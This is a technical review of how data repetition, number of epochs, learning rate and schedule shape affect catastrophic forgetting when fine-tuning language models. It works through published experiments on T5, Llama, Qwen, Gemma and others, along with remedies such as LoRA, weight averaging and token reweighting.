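The best-known evidence that it does comes from Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*. They wanted to update T5, a model with 737 million weights, by training it to fill in blanks in recent news articles. This is continued pretraining, not supervised fine-tuning. To measure forgetting, they used 17,474 fill-in-the-blank statements of facts that do not change, such as where somebody was born. T5 completed 24.2% of them correctly before the news training. These are its scores after plain training, with no special method to limit forgetting:

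| News corpus | Passes | Steps | Old facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 221,779 articles | 4 | 25,000 | 12.9% |
| A random tenth | 8 | 5,000 | 11.9% |
| The earlier half of that tenth | 8 | 2,500 | 9.7% |

The model forgot more in the second run than in the first, even though the second run had only a fifth as many steps. All the runs had the same peak learning rate and schedule shape, so the sum of learning rates in the second run was also a fifth as large. The amount of training therefore cannot explain the extra forgetting, and Jang and colleagues concluded that repeating the same data is a critical cause of forgetting.

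The gap is only 1.0 percentage point, though, and elsewhere in the same work Jang and colleagues give the eight-pass score as 11.2% instead of 11.9%, a difference almost as large. Better support comes from six training methods designed to limit forgetting, which they also ran on both corpora. In five of the six, the model again kept fewer old facts after eight passes over the tenth of the data than after four passes over all of it.

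The effect is probably real, but repetition may not cause it, because the corpus shrank as the number of passes grew. The second and third runs both made eight passes, so repetition cannot explain why the third scored 2.2 points lower with half the steps. A smaller and narrower corpus might explain it, although in five of the six other variants the model kept more old facts on the smaller corpus.

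Two further results from Jang and colleagues suggest that the number of passes does not matter much. When they continued the third run with eight passes over the later half of the articles, the score fell only from 9.7% to 9.4%. Nearly all of the damage had happened in the first phase, as one would expect if forgetting comes fast and then levels off. They also repeated the eight-pass run on the tenth at a learning rate of 1e-4 instead of 1e-3, and the model answered 17.5% of the old facts correctly. Eight passes at the low rate did much less damage than four at the high one. The model also learned less from the news at the low rate, completing 15.2% of a set of new facts, compared with 18.8% at the high rate and 8.9% before training.

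A cleaner test keeps the number of steps fixed and changes only how often the examples repeat. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using worked solutions thousands of tokens long. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, a newer OLMo model, for 51,200 steps with one example per step. One run made a single pass over 51,200 examples, and another made 128 passes over 400. Each run had its own warmup and cosine decay, so the learning rates summed over all steps were also equal.

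The models trained for many passes memorised their training examples completely, and their validation loss kept rising, but they forgot no more than the model trained for a single pass and did far better on the target tasks. If repetition were itself a strong cause of forgetting, training for 128 passes should have caused noticeably more of it.

This result does not transfer directly to narrow fine-tuning of an aligned model. Kopiczko and colleagues started from base models, which have no instruction tuning and so no trained refusals or conversational habits to lose. Their data also covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation, so even a random sample of 400 examples is varied. Four hundred examples of one narrow task, repeated 128 times, could do more harm. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, trained only on news, at a learning rate high enough to destroy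 about half of the measured knowledge in every plain run.

Repetition may matter more for how long the new skill lasts. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to forget a fact faster if they learned it from repeated identical text rather than from paraphrases. It also cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026), in which more epochs of reasoning training could produce a model that was better at first but worse after later reinforcement learning. Anyone planning to fine-tune the same model several times therefore has a reason to limit repetition, separate from preserving the model's original abilities.

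### How much a model forgets in a single pass

Avoiding repetition is not enough if the first pass already does serious damage. Kalajdzievski studied training without repetition, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B chat for 260 steps of 32 examples each, with no example intended to appear twice. The study used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. It tested six values of the rank, the number that sets the size of these additions, from 8 to 256.

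There were two training sets, the OpenOrca instructions and the text of 100 news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for the model to have read. Forgetting was the loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ against the original model's own predictions, measured on Wikipedia articles. Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps as warmup and found that, for the rest, forgetting was close to a straight-line function of the fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{ft}$:

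$$\mathcal{L}_f \approx -c\,\mathcal{L}_{ft} + s$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news, so each reduction of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news (the $R^2$ values), and it was nearly the same for every rank.

The fine-tuning loss in turn followed a power law in the number of steps $N$ and the number of trained weights $P$:

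$$\mathcal{L}_{ft}(P,N) = c_{ft}\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} + s_{ft}$$

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. Forgetting followed a curve of the same form turned upside down, so it rose with every step, but by less each time. Putting the published constants for OpenOrca into the two formulas gives these values for rank 8, which trains about 20 million weights:

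| Step | Fine-tuning loss | Forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 130 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 260 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Stopping halfway, at step 130, would lower forgetting by about 0.05 and leave the fine-tuning loss about 0.03 higher. Kalajdzievski concludes that early stopping cannot avoid forgetting, in the sense that it reduces forgetting only by reducing learning in proportion. Stopping after one epoch is a form of early stopping, so this conclusion would apply to it too.

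The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Kalajdzievski neither varied nor reported the learning rate. A different rate could put the model on a different line, with less forgetting for the same fine-tuning loss. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6 million weights. They pretrained the models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various learning rates until all reached the same loss on Spanish text. The models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English, so forgetting did not depend on the fine-tuning loss alone.

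Kalajdzievski's appendix also contains evidence that the line is specific to one recipe. It adds runs with other methods and sizes, including full fine-tuning, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which trains only about a million weights. On these runs, the line accounted for 18.5% of the variation in forgetting, while the formula with $P$ and $N$ accounted for 87%. The line predicted too little forgetting for IA3 and for training only the top three layers.

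It is also unclear whether the news run avoided repeating text. To do so, it needed 8,320 different examples of up to 512 tokens, or about 83 from each of 100 articles. That would be possible only if most of the examples were very short or overlapped. The OpenOrca runs don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that a model can forget without seeing anything twice.

Zheng and colleagues found the same with ordinary test scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for one epoch on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems, and its average general score fell from 66.9 to 64.2 at a learning rate of 5e-6. At 2e-5, they describe the forgetting as significant. One epoch on 110,000 programming examples at 5e-6 instead raised the average general score from 68.9 to 71.5. With the number of epochs fixed at one, the outcome depended on the data and the learning rate.

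An epoch is a poor unit for a safety limit because its length depends on the size of the dataset. At a batch size of 16, one epoch takes 94 steps on the 1,501 bar-exam questions in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, but 6,875 steps, about 73 times as many, on a dataset of 110,000 examples.

### What happens in the second and third pass

In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions and then for two epochs on 4,046 examples of using software tools. At a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 32, the model learned to use the tools but lost much of its ability to answer chemistry questions, and the loss began early in the tool training. Joshi and colleagues infer that too many epochs are not the main problem and that reducing the number would not prevent catastrophic forgetting.

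Joshi and colleagues tested chemistry and tool use throughout training, but they tested general abilities only at the end of each task. They therefore observed the early collapse only in a skill the model had just learned. General abilities may well collapse early too, since Zheng and colleagues saw nearly complete forgetting of old answers within 150 steps, but the Joshi experiment does not establish this.

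Changing the other settings prevented the forgetting. With a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, the model learned the tools in two epochs and kept both its chemistry and its general abilities. Assuming cosine decay to zero, the learning rates summed over all steps come to about 2.5e-3 for those two epochs, compared with about 3.2e-3 for a single epoch at the harsher settings. By this measure, cutting the harsher run to one epoch would still have left it with more training than the two-epoch run at the gentler settings.

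They also compared two epochs with three on the chemistry questions. At low learning rates, the third epoch modestly improved performance on the target task and had little effect on retention. They did not test a single epoch in this comparison, so the result cannot show whether a second pass is harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that each further pass causes a similar amount of forgetting. Across their experiments, models trained for two epochs lost between 0 and 33 points of general ability, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

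O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the most direct support for limiting epochs. They work at Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on datasets from four customers. They scored each target task with an automatic judge that the customer had approved. Beyond about two epochs, validation loss rose and the judge's scores did not improve, while scores on IFEval, the test of instruction following, declined.

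They then checked whether the limit came from the number of steps or the number of passes. With more examples, each epoch contains more steps, so a limit on steps would be reached in fewer epochs. More examples lowered the loss, but the best number of epochs stayed at about two or fewer. This suggests that repetition matters for overfitting, but it does not show whether repetition also caused the decline in instruction following or whether the extra steps alone did.

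These results support stopping after around two passes rather than one, but they depend on the learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues chose their settings by validation loss, without considering retention. A lower rate delayed the rise in validation loss in the Llama 2 logs, so a rate chosen for retention might allow more passes before either problem appears.

### A checkpoint after one epoch is not a one-epoch run

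A convenient way to study the effect of epochs is to train once for three epochs, save the model after each pass and test all three versions. With cosine decay this gives a misleading answer, because the schedule stretches over the whole run. After one of three epochs the learning rate has completed only a third of its descent:

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta_{\max}} = \frac{1 + \cos(\pi/3)}{2} = 0.75$$

In a separate one-epoch run it would have reached zero by then. The average rate over the first pass also differs. If $u$ is the fraction of the three-epoch run completed, and there is no warmup, the sum of learning rates over the first third is proportional to

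$$\int_0^{1/3} \frac{1+\cos(\pi u)}{2}\,du = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\sin(\pi/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.304$$

The separate run lasts a third as long at an average of half the peak, which gives 1/6, or about 0.167. The first-epoch checkpoint has therefore had about 1.8 times as much training as the model from a real one-epoch run, after the same number of steps on the same examples. For the earlier example of 6,000 examples, a batch size of 16 and a peak of 1e-5, the figures are:

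| Model | Steps | Learning rate at that point | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one-epoch run | 375 | 0 | 1.9e-3 |
| Three-epoch run after pass 1 | 375 | 7.5e-6 | 3.4e-3 |
| Three-epoch run after pass 2 | 750 | 2.5e-6 | 5.3e-3 |
| Three-epoch run after pass 3 | 1,125 | 0 | 5.6e-3 |

Warmup reduces the difference but does not remove it. If the first 10% of each run is warmup, the learning rate at the end of the first of three epochs is 84% of its peak, and the sum of the learning rates over that epoch is 1.6 times the sum over the separate one-epoch run.

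The three passes of such a run contribute 61%, 33% and 6% of the total. A graph of its forgetting therefore tends to rise steeply during the first pass and flatten in the third, even if repetition has no effect. That shape is not proof that the first pass causes most of the forgetting and later passes add almost none. The first-epoch checkpoint also makes the one-epoch recipe look worse than it is, because the model has trained harder than the recipe would require.

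Training a separate model for each number of epochs removes this problem, but the longer runs still contain more training as well as more repetition. Different comparisons isolate different causes:

| Comparison | Held equal | What a difference in forgetting would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass and 3 passes over 6,000 examples, both at 1e-5 | Examples and peak rate | Repetition and extra training together |
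| 3 passes over 6,000 examples and 1 pass over 18,000, both at 1e-5 | Steps and sum of learning rates | Repeated instead of fresh examples |
| 1 pass at 3e-5 and 3 passes at 1e-5, both over 6,000 examples | Examples and sum of learning rates | A few large steps instead of many small ones |

The first comparison matches the choice most people face, which is when to stop training on a fixed set of examples, but it does not show what caused the result. In the second comparison, by Kopiczko and colleagues, repetition did not add to forgetting. The third matters for the whole recipe because it sets the advice to make one pass against the advice to use a small learning rate.

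### Fewer passes or smaller steps

Using a low learning rate conflicts with training for only one epoch when the dataset is small. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, once the learning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, consistent with gradient flow. With a fixed set of examples and a fixed batch size, doubling the steps requires twice as many passes over the data.

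Training for a single pass means either using a higher learning rate or training the model less. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, a lower learning rate with more steps caused less forgetting at the same loss on the new data, although the benefit shrank as the rate fell. If repeating the data does little harm by itself, two passes at half the learning rate should be better than one pass at the full rate.

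Joshi and colleagues found that three epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5 did not match the chemistry gains of two epochs at 2e-5. By the gradient-flow rule, however, halving the learning rate calls for about twice as many epochs, so a fair test would have needed about four epochs at 1e-5.

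## The size of the learning rate

In a run of fixed length, a lower learning rate means both smaller steps and less training in total. Most experiments change the two together, so they rarely show which one matters. They can still show how much general ability a lower rate preserves and how much it reduces performance on the target task.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. It notes that many reports of severe forgetting came from experiments at learning rates such as 5e-6 or 2e-5, and it finds that 1e-6 avoided much of the damage with little loss of performance on the fine-tuning task.

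### Medical calculations and product matching

Lin and colleagues chose two tasks that open models do poorly, because poor performance is the usual reason to fine-tune. In MedCalc, the model reads a short patient note and calculates a medical quantity, such as a stroke-risk score. The dataset has about 10,100 training examples with worked solutions and 1,050 test examples. In ESCI, the model decides whether a product is an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. One version of the ESCI training data has 49,000 examples whose answers are only the label. The other has 34,176 examples that also include reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. About two thirds of the pairs are exact matches, so the ESCI score is the average of the model's accuracies on the four classes.

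The general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. It excludes tests on which the original model scored below 50%, so for Gemma 3 4B it covers only IFEval and GSM8K. MedCalc and ESCI runs lasted 20 epochs at a batch size of 16, with AdamW and a cosine schedule. Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best target score from each run and measured its general abilities. This imitates a user who puts the target task first, so forgetting did not affect which checkpoint they kept.

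On MedCalc, the two lower rates gave these scores, in percent:

| Model | Target at 1e-6 | Target at 5e-6 | General at 1e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the target task but kept 31 more points of general ability. The target-task difference was largest for Qwen2.5-3B, at 5.1 points, while Gemma scored slightly better on MedCalc at the lower rate. Joshi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where higher rates could increase the gain on the new task but greatly reduced older abilities.

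The lower rate also gave the better balance on ESCI when the answers included reasoning. Even at that rate, the model lost general ability in some runs and fell noticeably short on the target task in others.

The best rate also depended on the model and dataset. Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, for two epochs on the 395,000 mathematics problems of MetaMathQA, with a batch size of 128. A rate of 5e-6 gave the best balance, and 5e-7 was low enough to hurt the target score.

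The measured damage also depends on which general tests are used. Training on MedCalc at 5e-6 did less damage on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense than on the original three tests. Joshi and colleagues also found less damage on tests that only require a choice than on tests that require a written answer. The saving of 31 points therefore applies to writing code, solving problems and following instructions, and would probably be smaller for factual knowledge.

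### Smaller steps or less training

Even a learning rate of 1e-6 adds up over 20 epochs of MedCalc, which take about 12,600 steps. If the cosine curve falls to zero, the learning rates sum to 6.3e-3, more than three times the 1.9e-3 of the earlier example with one epoch at a peak of 1e-5. At 5e-6 the sum is 3.2e-2. The 5e-6 run, which forgot more, therefore had both a learning rate and a summed learning rate five times as large as the 1e-6 run.

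Picking the best checkpoint from each run did not remove this difference, because target scores usually peaked late. For example, Gemma 3 4B at 1e-6 peaked around epoch 12. Comparing the 20-epoch run at 1e-6 with a separate four-epoch run at 5e-6 could isolate the effect of step size, because the learning rates in both runs add up to the same total. Lin and colleagues did not report this comparison, so it is unclear from their MedCalc results how much of the damage came from large steps.

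Step size probably has some effect of its own, since Rofin et al. and Marek et al. both found more forgetting at higher learning rates even when loss on the new data was equal. But neither experiment shows that step size explains most of a gap as large as 31 points.

The late peaks are also evidence against combining a very low rate with a single epoch. A separate one-epoch run on MedCalc at 1e-6 would have a twentieth as much training as the 20-epoch run. It would probably forget very little, but there is no reason to expect it to reach 53% on the target task.

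### Why bare labels tolerated a higher rate

When the ESCI answers contained only the label, a learning rate of 5e-6 gave about as good a balance as 1e-6. Shorter training cannot explain this, because the label-only dataset was larger, so each epoch had more steps.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. Most tokens in the MedCalc solutions are easy, with a median probability close to 1. The hard ones include specialised facts, such as the factor for converting an opioid dose.

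Their analysis replaces the real weight update with a simpler one, exponential tilting, that acts directly on the model's probabilities. Let $q(a)$ be the model's probability for token $a$ at some point in the answer, and $p(a)$ its probability in the training data, smoothed so that it is never zero. One step then gives

$$q_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1-\lambda}\,p(a)^{\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1-\lambda}\,p(b)^{\lambda}}$$

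where $\lambda$ is the size of the step. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ the model jumps straight to the training data's probabilities.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and one has a probability of 0.9 in the data. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a model's probability for this token moves from 0.8 to 0.813. If the token is hard for the model, with a starting probability of 0.01, it moves to 0.0195. The loss depends on the logarithm of the probability, which changes by 0.016 in the first case and by 0.67 in the second, more than 40 times as much.

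Lin and colleagues derive from this model of training that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the expected number of hard tokens per example. By that rule, the learning rate could be five times higher for bare labels than for answers with reasoning if the labels contained a twenty-fifth as many hard tokens. That ratio is plausible if the reasoning is long.

Another possible explanation is that training on written reasoning changes how the model reasons in text, which GSM8K directly tests, while bare labels give it no new style of reasoning to imitate. The ESCI comparison cannot separate this effect from that of the number of hard tokens.

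### A bound on the damage

Lin and colleagues use the same simplified update to argue that smaller steps are a safer way to reach a given improvement on the target task. They measure both the improvement and the damage as changes in average loss.

A step of size $\lambda$ improves the target loss by roughly $\mu\lambda - C_2\lambda^2$. Here $\mu$ is the smallest distance between the model's probabilities and the target data's during the run, and the squared term corrects for the step's length. The same step raises the loss on general text by at most about $A\lambda + C_1\lambda^2$, where $A$ depends largely on how strongly the hard tokens push the model. To reach a total improvement of $\Delta$ in $T$ equal steps, each step must have a size of about

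$$\lambda \approx \frac{\Delta}{\mu T} + \frac{C_2\Delta^2}{\mu^3T^2}$$

Putting this size into the limit for one step and multiplying by $T$ gives the bound in their formal theorem, apart from terms that shrink as $1/T^2$:

$$\text{damage} \le \frac{A\Delta}{\mu} + \left(\frac{A\,C_2}{\mu^3} + \frac{C_1}{\mu^2}\right)\frac{\Delta^2}{T}$$

More steps mean smaller steps, so they summarise this as

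$$\text{damage} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that depend on the model and data. (Substituting $\lambda$ for $1/T$ actually gives $\Delta\lambda$ in the second term, not $\Delta^2\lambda$, but this makes no difference while $\Delta$ is fixed.)

Only the second term shrinks as the steps get smaller. The bound never falls below $k_1\Delta$, however small $\lambda$ becomes, so the theorem allows substantial forgetting at any learning rate. The first term can also become very large, because $\mu$ approaches zero and $A\Delta/\mu$ grows as the model approaches the target data.

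An upper bound also cannot prove that large steps do more damage than small ones, because the actual damage could be far below the bound for both. In the earlier two-weight model, one large step did less damage than many tiny ones when the old ability depended on the slowly changing weight.

The theorem also does not explain the size of the effect on MedCalc. Its derivation assumes small steps, for which the second term is only a small correction to the first. A small correction seems unlikely to account for 31 points, although test scores do not have to change in proportion to loss. The theorem also holds $\Delta$ fixed, which the experiment did not do. The theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit from smaller steps, but the case for a low learning rate rests on the experiments.

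### A lower rate compared with other remedies

Lin and colleagues also tested five methods meant to reduce forgetting, each at both learning rates:

- **L2 regularisation** adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values.
- **LoRA**, which Kalajdzievski also used, trains only small additions to the weights.
- **Weight averaging** (a method called WiSE-FT) mixes the fine-tuned weights with the original ones after training.
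- **FLOW** gives each example a weight of $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the original model's loss on it and $\tau$ is usually the median of these losses. Examples that the model already finds easy count for more, and the weights stay fixed throughout training.
- **TALR** (token-adaptive loss reweighting), their own method, does something similar for single tokens and updates the weights at every step. A token with probability $p$ gets the weight $p^{1/\tau}$, with a minimum of 0.01. At $\tau = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 has a weight of 0.01.

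FLOW comes from Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on MetaMathQA, FLOW preserved 5.4% more accuracy on older abilities than plain fine-tuning and gave up 0.8% on GSM8K. On MedCalc, the averages over the same three models were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Target at 1e-6 | General at 1e-6 | Target at 5e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
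|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 1e-6 kept more general ability than every method at 5e-6, including the special ones, and came within 2.4 points of the best target score. TALR at 5e-6 scored 0.8 points higher than plain fine-tuning at 1e-6 on MedCalc but 19 points lower on the general tests.

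At a learning rate of 5e-6, TALR was a clear improvement on plain fine-tuning, scoring 12 points higher on general ability and 1.7 points lower on the target task. At 1e-6, it scored only 2.5 points higher on general ability and 3.3 points lower on the target. Lin and colleagues overstate the results when they describe TALR as consistently better than the alternatives. For example, FLOW beat it on both scores for Gemma at 5e-6.

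It is also unclear why TALR works. Lin and colleagues set $\tau$ to the median loss in each batch. For Qwen3-4B, this gave a best MedCalc score of 58.3%, compared with only 21.7% when they fixed $\tau$ at 1. They attribute the lower score to $\tau = 1$ making the weights of hard tokens too small. But values below 1 make those weights even smaller, so this explanation works only if the median loss is usually above 1. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that models already predict most tokens confidently.

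They also tried a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for departing from the original model's predictions. It made almost no difference at learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6 or 2e-5. They tried only one coefficient, 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have had more effect.

The table's comparison is not a fair test of LoRA, which scores very poorly in it. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but Lin and colleagues ran both at the same two rates. Raising the rate increased LoRA's average target score from 18% to 27%, and its score on Gemma from 22% to 39%. Since its scores were still rising this quickly, LoRA probably needs a higher rate than either of these.

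LoRA's average general score is also suspect. Gemma with LoRA scored exactly 12.41% at both rates, while plain fine-tuning at 1e-6 left it at 67.3%. Two different runs are unlikely to collapse to the same score, so a fault in the evaluation seems more likely than forgetting. Without Gemma, LoRA averages 66% on the general tests at 5e-6, compared with 44% for plain fine-tuning, as one would expect if LoRA had barely changed the models. A fair test would raise LoRA's rate until its target score matched full fine-tuning's, then compare what each model had forgotten.

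A later comparison on programming tests also gives mixed results. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), TALR beat LoRA on two Qwen2.5-Math models, 34.7 to 30.2 on one and 43.6 to 43.2 on the other. On Qwen3-4B-Base, LoRA raised the average score from 39.7 to 45.7, while TALR raised it to 40.7.

### The same rate on other models and data

A learning rate that is safe for one model can damage another. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three models for one epoch to limit forgetting. The general score below is the average of five tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and common sense. The target score is GSM8K for the mathematics data and HumanEval for the code data.

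| Model | Data | Rate | Target before and after | General before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mathematics | 5e-6 | 79.0 → 80.3 | 68.9 → 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mathematics | 2e-5 | 79.0 → 73.9 | 68.9 → 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Mathematics | 5e-6 | 80.5 → 79.3 | 72.2 → 72.6 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | Mathematics | 5e-6 | 80.4 → 81.5 | 72.0 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Code | 5e-6 | 59.2 → 62.2 | 68.9 → 71.5 |
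| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Code | 2e-5 | 59.2 → 60.4 | 68.9 → 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Code | 5e-6 | 82.3 → 83.1 | 72.2 → 74.2 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | Code | 5e-6 | 72.6 → 75.8 | 72.0 → 72.6 |

Their paper's text gives Llama's general score before the mathematics training as 66.9, but the five test results average 68.9, so the drop at a learning rate of 5e-6 was 4.7 points, not 2.7.

At a learning rate of 2e-5, a single epoch of training on mathematics lowered Llama's general ability by 46 points and also made it worse at GSM8K. The lower rate was better on both counts, so there was no trade-off in this case. Much of the collapse probably came from answers in the wrong form. Llama's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84% to 9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, which has four options per question, it fell from 74% to 12%, when guessing would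 give 25%. A model that had only lost knowledge would still guess correctly more often than that.

When three models were trained on the same mathematics data at a learning rate of 5e-6, Qwen's general score did not fall, Llama's fell by 4.7 points, and Ministral's fell by 14.6. Freezing Ministral's bottom layer reduced its loss by 6.5 points without lowering its mathematics scores.

The training data made just as much difference. Zheng and colleagues used a batch size of 128, a 10% warmup and a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak. If they used all of MetaMathQA, the learning rates summed over all steps come to about 8.4e-3 for the mathematics run at 5e-6 and about 9.4e-3 for the code run at 2e-5. The code run had slightly more training by this measure and a peak rate four times as high, but it barely changed Llama's general score. Neither the learning rate nor the amount of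 training can explain why the mathematics data did more harm.

The improvement in Llama's average score after code training at 5e-6 came entirely from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, where its score rose from 53% to 67%. The other four scores fell slightly on average.

### Very short runs

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) swept learning rates in much shorter runs. They fine-tuned three Qwen models on 256 examples for one epoch, or about 16 steps, at 1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5. The target tasks were MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and C-STANCE, in which the model judges the stance of a Chinese text. They ran each combination twice, for a total of 36 runs. At 1e-5, every model became worse at the task it was training on.

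A separate sweep trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 C-STANCE examples for 64 steps. Cho and colleagues then tested the model on four other tasks, covering science questions, common sense and simple arithmetic. The changes below are in percentage points, and the last column is the share of originally correct answers on those four tasks that stayed correct:

| Learning rate | Target task | Average of four other tasks | Worst of the four | Correct answers kept |
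|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97% |
| 3e-7 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 95% |
| 1e-6 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 90% |
| 3e-6 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82% |
| 1e-5 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 33% |

Retention fell steadily as the learning rate rose, and the lowest rate also gave the largest gain. That gain may come mainly from a change in which of the three stance labels the model prefers, because 64 steps at 1e-7 can move a weight by only about 6.4e-6. The gain at 3e-7 varied widely between the two runs, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

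These results do not show that 1e-5 should always be avoided. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE for one epoch at that rate. Its C-STANCE score rose by 27.8 points, from 52% to 80%, while its average on the four other tasks fell by 4.3 points. The same model had got worse at C-STANCE when trained at 1e-5 on 256 examples. The two experiments used separate protocols, so the cause of this difference is unclear. Cho and colleagues say their sweeps do not establish a universally safe learning rate.

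### Uneven damage

Average scores can make a learning rate look safer than it is. At 3e-6, Qwen3-1.7B lost only 3 points on average across the four other tasks, but almost 20 on the worst of them. Gains can also hide losses within a single task. After Qwen3-4B trained on MedQA at 1e-6, 3.56% of its answers on the other tasks went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 points, which would suggest no forgetting.

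Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, found that a model forgot more of a safety task when the next stage of training used a higher learning rate. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on ordinary question answering, for 100 steps each, with rates up to 2e-5 in the second stage. The safety tasks included recognising toxic statements about 13 groups of people and answering questions designed to expose social bias (BBQ). Forgetting can affect some groups of people more than others.

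At a learning rate of 1e-5, just 100 steps of training on school science questions reduced accuracy on BBQ from 98% to 55%. A third stage with only 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original scores. As with the refusals that Zheng and colleagues recovered using ten examples, this suggests that the model had kept most of what it had learned.

Ung and colleagues measured unevenness by subtracting the overall drop in accuracy from the drop for each group. The largest gap appeared after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points overall, but by 48 points for statements about Muslims. Statements about Muslims also had the largest drop after both of the other question-answering tasks. For example, the drop after the science questions was 14 points, compared with 7 overall. On BBQ, questions about age and disability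 were among the four most affected of nine categories each time.

These group results all come from runs at 1e-5 with a batch size of 16. Ung and colleagues say they set out to study batch size, but they report no comparison of batch sizes. They also do not break down the group results by learning rate, so it is unknown whether a lower rate reduces forgetting equally for every group.

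## Warmup, cosine decay and other learning-rate schedules

Most of the learning rates compared so far were peak rates, but a run with warmup and cosine decay spends only part of its time near the peak. Two runs with the same peak and length can still differ in how much they train the model and when they take their largest steps.

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned language models with cosine decay and with a constant learning rate, for the same amount of training, and then compared their general abilities. The evidence on whether cosine decay reduces forgetting is therefore indirect, and some of it counts against cosine decay.

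### When each schedule takes its large steps

A constant schedule uses the peak learning rate at every step. Linear decay lowers the rate to zero at a steady pace, while cosine decay stays near the peak longer at the start and near zero longer at the end. Warmup-stable-decay holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in the last part.

The table gives the share of the total learning rate that falls in each quarter of a run, excluding warmup. The warmup-stable-decay figures are based on an assumed linear decay to zero over the last fifth of the run.

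| Schedule | Sum of learning rates (constant = 1) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Linear decay | 0.5 | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| Cosine decay | 0.5 | 48% | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 0.9 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 17% |

Linear and cosine decay add up to the same total learning rate over a run and never differ by more than about 11% of the peak, so any benefit of cosine decay probably comes from decay in general. Warmup keeps the first few steps small, while Adam has averaged only a few gradients. With a 10% warmup, a cosine run takes its largest steps just after the first tenth of training, when the loss on the new task is usually still high.

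### Why the shape might matter

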